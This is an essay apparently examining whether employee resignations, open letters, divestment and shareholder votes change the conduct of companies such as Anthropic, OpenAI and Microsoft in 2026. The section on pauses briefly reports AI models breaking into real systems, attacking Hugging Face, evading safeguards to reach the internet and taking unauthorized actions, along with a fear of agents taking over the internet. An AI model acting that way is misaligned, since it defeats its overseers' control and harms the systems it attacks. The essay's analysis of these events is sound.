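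Ai2 and EleutherAI also publish models for anyone to download. An army could use one without signing a contract, leaving staff no contract to protest. They could still object to publishing a model at all, but that is a different dispute, because withholding the model would affect every other user too. For all these reasons, a lack of protest at an AI charity would be weak evidence that its leaders listen to their staff. A charity with a large defence contract and divided employees would be a much better test.

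### Where the disputed work went

| | MIT, 1969–73 | Stanford, 1969–70 | KAIST, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who protested | Students and professors | Students and professors | Researchers at other universities |
| Main demand | Stop weapons research | Stop classified, chemical-weapons and counterinsurgency research | Promise not to build autonomous weapons without meaningful human control |
| What the university gave up | The laboratory and about $5 million a year | SRI, and classified research on campus | Nothing it said it had planned |
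| Level of concession | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | A change of words |
| Military work afterwards | Continued at Draper | Continued at SRI | Continued at KAIST |

Universities may be quicker to give up their connection with disputed work than to stop the work, because secret research conflicts with their purpose whatever the research is for. Johnson later recalled that the question for him was whether missile guidance belonged on a campus, because "the concept of a university is based on open research". A trustee who supported the war could agree that classified research should leave the university. Moving it to a separate nonprofit fully met that objection, but did not address objections to the missiles themselves.

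Military work can also continue after a company withdraws, as Project Maven did under other contractors. The universities' withdrawals caused the Pentagon less disruption. Google left it to find a replacement, but MIT handed over the whole team with its contracts intact, and the Pentagon's head of research helped to arrange the transfer. Closing the laboratory instead might have delayed Trident, but it would also have put about 1,700 people out of work over a war that most of them had no say in, which is a reasonable argument for what MIT did.

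Two separations from the same period can't establish a rule about nonprofits. Students in 1969 faced conscription, and they could occupy buildings, which software engineers rarely attempt. Both cases are also famous because the protesters won something, and later campaigns at MIT achieved less. According to The Tech's *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (2024), protesters built a shantytown on campus in 1990 to demand that MIT sell its South African investments, but MIT did not sell them. MIT was a private charity on both occasions, so charity status alone can't explain what it did in 1970.

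The activists who wanted to convert the laboratories instead of separating them never saw their idea fully tried, but it was partly tried at Lincoln. After the protests, MIT pressed Lincoln to find more civilian work. In 1970–71 Lincoln's air traffic control staff grew from 10 to 28, with about half the money coming from outside the military, and the lab began a project to detect air pollution. Civilian projects were still a small part of Lincoln's work. But MIT had kept what Hirschman calls voice there, whereas at Draper it had chosen exit and could no longer ask for even small changes.

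## Do resignations and public warnings over safety change a developer's conduct?

MIT lost its say over missile guidance when it gave up the Draper Laboratory, and employees who resign over safety lose their say in much the same way. They can no longer object in a meeting or sign an internal petition. Their departure can still affect the developer in four ways, and one resignation may combine several of them:

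- **Loss of skill.** This matters mainly when the person is very hard to replace or many people leave together.
- **Information.** Former employees can tell the public or a regulator what they learned in the job, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. They have a limited supply, because they stop learning new things about the company when they leave.
- **A signal to colleagues.** Anyone can say they are worried. Someone who gives up a well-paid job shows that they mean it, and colleagues who privately agree may decide to speak up or leave too.
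- **A rival.** People who leave can found or join a competitor. They can then take customers and recruits from their old employer, and show that a company can work differently.

### Should critics stay or leave?

The usual argument against resigning, made by Hirschman, is that it leaves a less critical staff behind. New recruits may not make up for the loss. Suppose 20 of the 50 people on a safety team would object to releasing a model before its tests were finished, and ten of the 20 resign in protest. People who apply for the vacant jobs know why they are vacant, and only one of the ten new recruits shares the objection. The team now has 11 critics instead of 20, so managers will hear less opposition to the next early release. Critics who stay can also see test results before outsiders do, and they may be able to fix a problem without publicising it.

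People who favour leaving argue that managers can ignore a critic who will never resign. The critic's work also improves the company's models, and their presence reassures customers and regulators that careful people are in charge. Leaving can get harder with time as an employee's salary and shares grow.

The case for staying rather than resigning is much like Anthropic's case against pausing alone, which is that less careful people would take over. That may be true in both cases, but there is almost always someone less careful, so the argument can justify nearly any compromise. It is more convincing from people who can say in advance what would make them leave.

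### Did the departures that founded Anthropic make AI safer?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president for research, left in December 2020 after disagreements over how to develop AI safely, and several colleagues left around the same time. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, according to ABC7 New York's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI lost some of the main researchers behind its GPT-3 language model, but it still released ChatGPT less than two years after Amodei left.

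Anthropic's founders also hoped to influence the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and its competitors would have to compete on safety as well.

Some safety practices spread between developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own in May 2024. This order suggests OpenAI and Google DeepMind were partly copying Anthropic. However, the British government was also asking developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one anyway.

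Anthropic also added to OpenAI's competition. It had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI employees later told reporters that their managers had rushed to release ChatGPT that autumn after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot. If the employees are right, Anthropic helped start the chatbot race even though it was founded out of caution and had not yet released a product.

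Anthropic has since become one of the fastest developers. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's founding probably spread safety practices and also sped up competition. Most of those practices were new procedures, which companies can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The competition is harder to undo. But Google already had capable chatbots in 2022, and Amodei and his colleagues might have helped OpenAI move even faster if they had stayed. Nobody can say whether AI would be safer today if they had stayed.

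### How Axon's advisers resigned over a Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop attacks on schools.

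Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project three days later. Nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations the next day, but Smith had already said in his statement that he regretted some members' decision to withdraw.

The nine board members who resigned were outside advisers, so Axon lost no engineers. Their departure mattered because it showed the public that the company had ignored advisers it had appointed. Smith also had little to lose by giving way, since the drone had no customers yet. Other critics had attacked the plan from the day Axon announced it, so the board members were not solely responsible for his decision.

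Smith had promised only to pause the Taser drone project. By the end of 2025 Axon still wasn't selling a Taser drone, but it had bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and soldiers, and Dedrone, which detects hostile drones. It also set up a new advisory council.

An earlier success of the old board was less durable. In 2019 the board persuaded Axon not to put facial recognition on body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, complained that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert review. If he and his colleagues had stayed, they could have made that objection before the trial began, though Axon had ignored their vote in 2022.

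### Sharma's resignation and the July letter

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team. He had worked on defences against bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that he left on 9 February 2026 and posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

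Sharma's departure had no visible effect on Anthropic's conduct. Later that month the company dropped its pause promise, which Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* called a core safety commitment. Sharma's letter was hard to act on. He made no specific demand that managers could meet, and he gave the public no example of Anthropic betraying its values, which left reporters with nothing to check.

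The next large warning came from current employees of the leading AI companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The short statement was about automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for deliberately slowing this development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one immediately.

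A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

The letter barely counts as moral pressure on employers, because many of them agreed with it. Amodei signed, along with four of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

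Signatories disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained how such a letter might still help. He signed because it would create "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Researchers at every company may privately want to slow down, but they can't act on this until they all know that the others want it too, and that everyone else knows this. A public list of names makes this known better than private conversations do. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

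### Why Coxon's resignation got so much attention

Jacob Coxon, one of the people who signed in July, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superhuman AI first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

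Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. By then his post had more than 115 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views and Sharma's had about one million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

Coxon was less senior than Leike or Sharma, and others had already made much the same argument. His resignation stood out partly because colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies were more worried. A third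 researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies suggest that employees who resign and employees who stay can support the same warning. Coxon's sacrifice drew attention to the warning, and his colleagues could confirm it because they still saw Anthropic's work from inside. The replies also show that Anthropic still had critics on its staff seven months after Sharma left. But Anthropic may be unusual, because its leaders say similar things. Staff at a company that denied the danger would risk more by agreeing with someone who had just resigned.

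Timing probably helped Coxon too. Lichtenberg points out that American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of people in one survey opposed building them rapidly. Many people were already suspicious of AI companies, mostly over electricity bills and local development. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. These can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right.

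Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

### Did the warnings lead chief executives to call for a slowdown?

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, days after Coxon resigned. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that mentions the two events together, and it would be easy to conclude that one caused the other. But Amodei and others in the industry had been moving towards this position for months:

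- **June:** Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.
- **July:** OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar but less serious incidents. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier".
- **3 September:** Sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
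- **7 or 8 September:** Coxon resigned. Fortune dated his post to the Monday, and the Associated Press to the Tuesday.
- **By 9 September:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no laboratory's safety methods were good enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his essay.
- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay.
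- **By 14 September:** Leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, as reported by Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also concluded that a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

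Neither reason depends on Coxon. Amodei also probably didn't work out a three-step international plan in four or five days, though the publicity could have led him to finish an existing draft sooner. Coxon most plausibly affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention. Dated drafts would settle how much Coxon influenced the essay's content. If Amodei had written most of it by August, Coxon can have had little influence on it.

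The other chief executives risked little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, since they would give up nothing until everyone did, and a company behind its competitors might even gain. Amodei's first step committed Anthropic to acting on its own. He promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company followed its safety commitments. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide, required others to act.

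### What the companies paused or delayed

Anthropic and OpenAI took several steps beyond making statements. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding good results, and pretraining means the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

| When | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic | Paused some tests of their models while adding monitoring | Models had broken into real computer systems |
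| By 1 September | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Halted some reinforcement learning | The same incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | An internal model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| September | Anthropic | Promised access for outside evaluators | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |
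| 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new leading model to help improve later ones | To limit recursive self-improvement |

The summer pauses came before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused them. The July letter might have contributed. Nolan wrote that the companies had paused training "partly in response" to growing concern among staff, which had produced the letter. But both companies were investigating incidents that gave them an obvious reason to pause regardless of staff concern. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need a pause if people followed its safety rules. This suggests the incidents changed Anthropic's mind.

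The pauses were also partial, and Nolan (2026) described them as temporary in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. It isn't clear whether this was one of the models whose training it delayed later that month.

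Government orders, rather than pressure from staff or campaigners, held up some finished products in the summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Neither the letter nor any resignation is known to have delayed a finished product.

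Anthropic's November delay is the change that moral pressure most plausibly helped bring about. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it, so the explanation for the summer pauses doesn't apply. By then the company had faced the July letter and Coxon's resignation, and some of its own safety researchers had agreed with him. The Center for AI Safety (2026) reported in its newsletter on 24 November that outside critics were also accusing Anthropic of recklessness as it went public.

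But Amodei had been arguing publicly for a slower pace since September, and if he believed his own argument, his staff didn't need to force him. He may also have wanted to show legislators that companies could afford to follow the rules he was proposing. Messages between managers and safety researchers from October and November might show whether anyone had threatened to leave.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a real but limited sacrifice. Amodei called it "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay could use up nearly half its lead. But even if the company stopped all its work for six weeks of the year and worked at twice last year's pace for the other 46, it would still make about 77% more progress than last year. It actually postponed only one stage of one model. Amodei said he would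 extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and Ortutay reported.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise is some evidence that a company with a reputation for safety can delay a model without frightening its shareholders.

Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). This move could matter more than the delay if the researchers keep working on safety after January. There is no clear public sign that any company set aside new money for safety because of the letter or the resignations.

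In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Anthropic's steps "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff think that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want American companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei replies in effect that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. People will see the six weeks as a small gesture if they agree with Lifland, or as close to the most a single company can safely do if they agree with Amodei.

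Employees of four large companies signed the July letter in significant numbers, but there is no public sign that Google or Meta paused training as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Legal form may explain the difference, since Google and Meta are ordinary corporations and OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. But OpenAI and Anthropic also had the most signatories, and OpenAI had the worst incident. Meta's models had also got into other organisations' systems, so an incident alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a pause. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could at least show whether the charity had a part in OpenAI's pauses by publishing when it learned of the incidents and what it asked the company to do.

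## What can divestment, shareholder votes and street protest achieve?

Most people who object to an AI developer's conduct have never worked there, so they can't threaten to resign. Some own its shares, often through a pension fund, and can sell them or vote them. Others march or go on hunger strike outside its offices.

If enough investors divest, a company's share price could fall, making it more expensive to raise money. Divestment can also stigmatize the company, so that customers, recruits and politicians avoid it even if the share price doesn't move.

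### Why selling shares costs a company so little

When an investor sells shares in Microsoft, the buyer is probably someone who cares less about the company's conduct, and Microsoft neither gains nor loses money in the trade. The sale can therefore hurt Microsoft only if buyers insist on a lower price. The company would then have to offer a higher return to anyone who buys new shares, which economists call a higher cost of capital, and some of its projects would no longer be worth doing.

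Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the size of this effect and found it tiny. An earlier presentation of their work, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), gives an approximate formula:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ *m* × *s* × *w* / (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*²)

Here *m* is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets, *s* is the fraction of the stock market that campaigners shun, *w* is the fraction of investors' wealth held by people who shun those shares, and *c* is the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest. If the two groups of shares nearly always rise and fall together, *c* is close to 1 and the last term is close to zero. Other investors can then swap ordinary shares for shunned ones with little extra risk. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton in *Engagement better than divestment for dirty companies*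 that some will do so "for almost no inducement".

For the US, Berk and van Binsbergen put *m* at 6%, *s* at 27%, *w* at 2% and *c* at 0.93. The cost of capital then rises by 0.0044 of a percentage point. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary company with the border police contract, is among the shunned companies and wants to raise $1 billion for a data centre:

| Wealth held by investors who shun the shares | Rise in the cost of capital | Extra cost to Larkfield |
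|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0044 points | $44,000 a year |
| 33% | 0.11 points | $1.1 million a year |
| 80% | 0.88 points | $8.8 million a year |

At today's level of ethical investing, divestment would cost Larkfield about a seventh of what it pays to replace one engineer. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors with more than 80% of the market would have to divest before companies changed their plans.

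They also checked their result against real share prices. When a company joined an index of socially responsible American firms, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. However, Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, found that investors demand a substantial extra return for holding shares that ethical funds avoid. If they are right, divestment costs companies more than the formula implies, though it might not improve their conduct. An AI developer short of money could cut its safety research before it gave up a profitable contract.

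The best-known divestment campaign was against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan reported in 1999 that it had little visible effect on those companies' share prices or on South African financial markets. By that measure, MIT's refusal to sell its South African investments in 1990 made almost no financial difference.

South Africa suffered much more when lenders withheld money. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks had commercial as well as moral reasons. Still, unlike a sale of shares between investors, a refusal to renew loans forces the borrower to find the money elsewhere.

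### Why it can be better to keep the shares and vote

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues that investors who care about a company's conduct should usually keep their shares and vote. Suppose a company could prevent $100 million of harm to the public by spending $60 million. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $60. If she values a dollar for other people as much as a tenth of a cent of her own, the net benefit of $40 million is worth $40,000 to her, so she votes to spend the money. If most shareholders care even this much, the company changes. If she sells instead, someone who cares less will probably buy her shares.

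The example assumes that shareholders agree about what counts as harm. That is reasonable for pollution but less so for military AI, where some investors think refusing to help the Pentagon does more harm than helping it. The model also assumes a binding vote, but most American shareholder proposals on social issues are only advisory.

Divestment attracts more publicity than voting. Broccardo and colleagues point out that the media cover a vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, but can run a new story every time a famous university or pension fund sells its shares. A committed minority too small to win a vote may therefore do more damage by selling. This fits the research on boycotts and media coverage. But a campaign can succeed this way even if its demand wouldn't benefit the public.

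### How Microsoft came to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's staff, shareholders and outside critics have all pressed it to stop serving the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, an engineer who worked on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, helped start the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, as he told In These Times for *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Microsoft had not authorised the event. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the company dismissed two organisers by phone within hours.

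Microsoft looked into the campaigners' complaint. In a public statement on 15 May 2025, it said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Later that month, Joe Lopez, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's Build conference, LeadDev reported.

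On 6 August The Guardian published a much more specific accusation, after a joint investigation with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had built a system on Azure that stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. It also reported that Nadella had met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give the unit a separate area of Azure.

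Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Before it was finished, dozens of employees occupied part of the headquarters in Redmond (Buncombe, 2025, *Protest at Microsoft HQ targets alleged ties to Israeli military operations*). On 26 August police arrested seven people who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Only two were current employees, and the others were former staff and outside activists, CTech reported. Police made 25 arrests in eight days, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired the two employees from the sit-in and two others who had protested on its premises (The Times of Israel, *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*).

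On 25 September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith told staff in an email, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On the scale of concessions this was a narrow withdrawal, since Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

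### Did the newspaper or the campaign change Microsoft's mind?

The Guardian's report is the better-supported cause of Microsoft's decision. Microsoft had already investigated the employees' concerns and cleared itself, but it reversed that conclusion within two months of the report. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy promises to customers. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) attributes the decision to journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to staff criticism.

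Press coverage alone wasn't enough, though. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) mentions that the agency had also published an investigation earlier that year. The August report differed because it described mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited. Managers could check much of the report against their own sales records and emails, and they only had to decide whether a customer had broken the rules, not whether the war was just.

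The Guardian's report also exposed Microsoft to legal risk. The recordings were on servers in Europe, where privacy law is strict, and IHRB reports that this risk alarmed the company. Under the decision rule, the report raised the expected cost of a lawsuit as well as the damage from bad publicity. Microsoft lost less by conceding, since it gave up only some of its business with one customer. Google could not get out of Project Nimbus as easily.

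The staff campaign probably still helped. Microsoft said it had opened its first review after hearing concerns from employees and the public, and its denial in May made the August report more embarrassing. Smith announced the cut-off in a message to employees that said, "I know many of you care about this topic". The sit-in in his office can't have caused the second review, which had begun 11 days earlier, but it may have made managers hurry.

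The press and the staff may also not be separate causes. Smith wrote that The Guardian had relied "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, which suggests that it had others inside. If employees supplied documents or checked facts, their leaks helped cause the cut-off even though their petitions and sit-ins had failed. Messages between Microsoft's managers from 6 to 15 August might show whether they discussed the protesters.

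### What followed the cut-off

The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. As with Project Maven, protesters could change what one supplier did without stopping the customer.

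The effects went further inside Microsoft. A team from headquarters flew to Israel and found that some units might have violated the company's code of ethics. The general manager of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left along with other senior staff, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management. IHRB suggests that the first review had found nothing partly because the best-informed employees had disclosed the least to investigators.

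Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company is tightening its checks on national security contracts before it signs them and reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Employees can now also report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. Davies and Abraham (2026) covered these changes for The Guardian in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The anonymous channel could help with the problem that the Israeli case exposed, because an engineer who knows what a customer is doing can tell headquarters without going through local managers.

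However, nobody working for Microsoft looked at the stored data, because it doesn't open customers' files in this kind of investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* also criticised the closing report for leaving out the departures in Israel. The cut-off has lasted more than 14 months, with no public sign that Microsoft has reversed it.

Campaigners wanted much more. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) publicised a letter it had sent to Microsoft with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined several of these groups in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business linked to serious abuses. Staff disrupted the Build conference in June for the third year running, according to The Arab Daily News' *No Azure for Apartheid*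 (2026). KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that, on the anniversary of their August protests, the organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an early victory, because institutions can promise a change and then fail to carry it out. Campaigners will need to keep watching Microsoft's new procedures, since outsiders can't easily see whether a contract review has become stricter.

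### How shareholders have voted

At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, a human rights proposal won more than 26% of the vote. It asked the company to report on how well it detects customers, including armed forces, who use its technology to commit abuses. The vote can't have caused the September cut-off, which came before the meeting. But Microsoft named shareholders, along with employees and the public, among the people whose concerns it had heard during 2025. The vote may also have encouraged it to adopt the procedures it announced in June.

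Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) names an order of Catholic nuns, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, as the lead filer. The nuns and 55 other shareholders own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, that is about 0.01% of the company. Shareholders with such a small stake can therefore make every large investor take a position, which they could never do by selling their shares.

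Shareholders may soon find it harder to bring proposals to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, is moving to end federal oversight of such votes. Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). After that, campaigners may depend on the company's goodwill to get proposals on the ballot.

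Investors have been much more willing to ask companies for information than to ask them to stop selling a product. A fund manager can support a study of a product's risks without deciding that the product is wrong or giving up any profit. In 2019, a year after Amazon's employees asked it to stop selling facial recognition to the police, shareholders voted on two proposals about the technology. One would have stopped sales to governments unless the board found that the sales didn't threaten civil rights, and it won about 2% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the risks and won about 28%. Amazon's board opposed both, and the company kept selling the software until the protests of 2020.

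At Alphabet, the founders' special shares make even a popular proposal look weak. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes, although they own far less than half the company. In 2024 a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation won less than a fifth of the total vote. At Palantir, 56% of non-insider investors recently backed an assessment of the company's effects on human rights, according to one of the nuns' co-filers at Microsoft. If a proposal at Alphabet won 56% of the other votes but the founders cast 51% of all votes against it, it would get only 27% of the total.

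Page and Brin control Alphabet, so a shareholder resolution they oppose is certain to fail, but campaigners can still publish how outside shareholders voted. Losing most of those votes embarrasses managers, and pension funds may raise the subject in private meetings. Founder control can also protect a concession. Broccardo and colleagues explain that if a company gives up profit for ethical reasons, a bidder who cares only about money can profit by buying it and reversing the policy. Nobody can do that to Alphabet unless Page and Brin agree to sell.

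### What changes when a developer is private or about to list?

A private company has no public share price for campaigners to push down, and they can't buy a few shares to get into its annual meeting. But it may need new money more often than an established company such as Microsoft. Refusing to join a funding round denies the company cash, which selling existing shares doesn't do.

Withholding money from a developer matters only if nobody else provides it. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because other investors will fund it instead. They think ethical investors do more good by paying for useful projects that would lose money and so wouldn't otherwise happen. For example, a fund that wanted safer AI might achieve more by paying for independent tests of models than by staying out of OpenAI's next funding round.

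A stock-market listing gives campaigners an unusually good opportunity because the company is selling new shares, reporters are studying it closely, and it has to describe its risks to investors. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training.

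Anthropic had already defended that decision by pointing to less careful rivals. It announced its six-week training delay that November, but no public evidence shows that the statement prompted the delay.

The statement did not prevent a record share sale. If the critics had persuaded investors to withhold $1 billion, Anthropic would have lost just over 1% of the $81.3 billion it raised, and other buyers would probably have replaced that money. The signatories may have cared more about the company's reputation than its share price. Anthropic depends on its reputation for safety to attract researchers, so the accusation could hurt recruitment even if investors ignored it.

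A stock market listing lets critics buy shares in Anthropic and attend its shareholder meetings, but they still can't outvote the founders on most matters. Broccardo and colleagues predicted that founders who expect pressure from shareholders might write the company's charter so that its voting rules favour them. Anthropic's voting rules could also protect its safety policies from shareholders who want faster growth.

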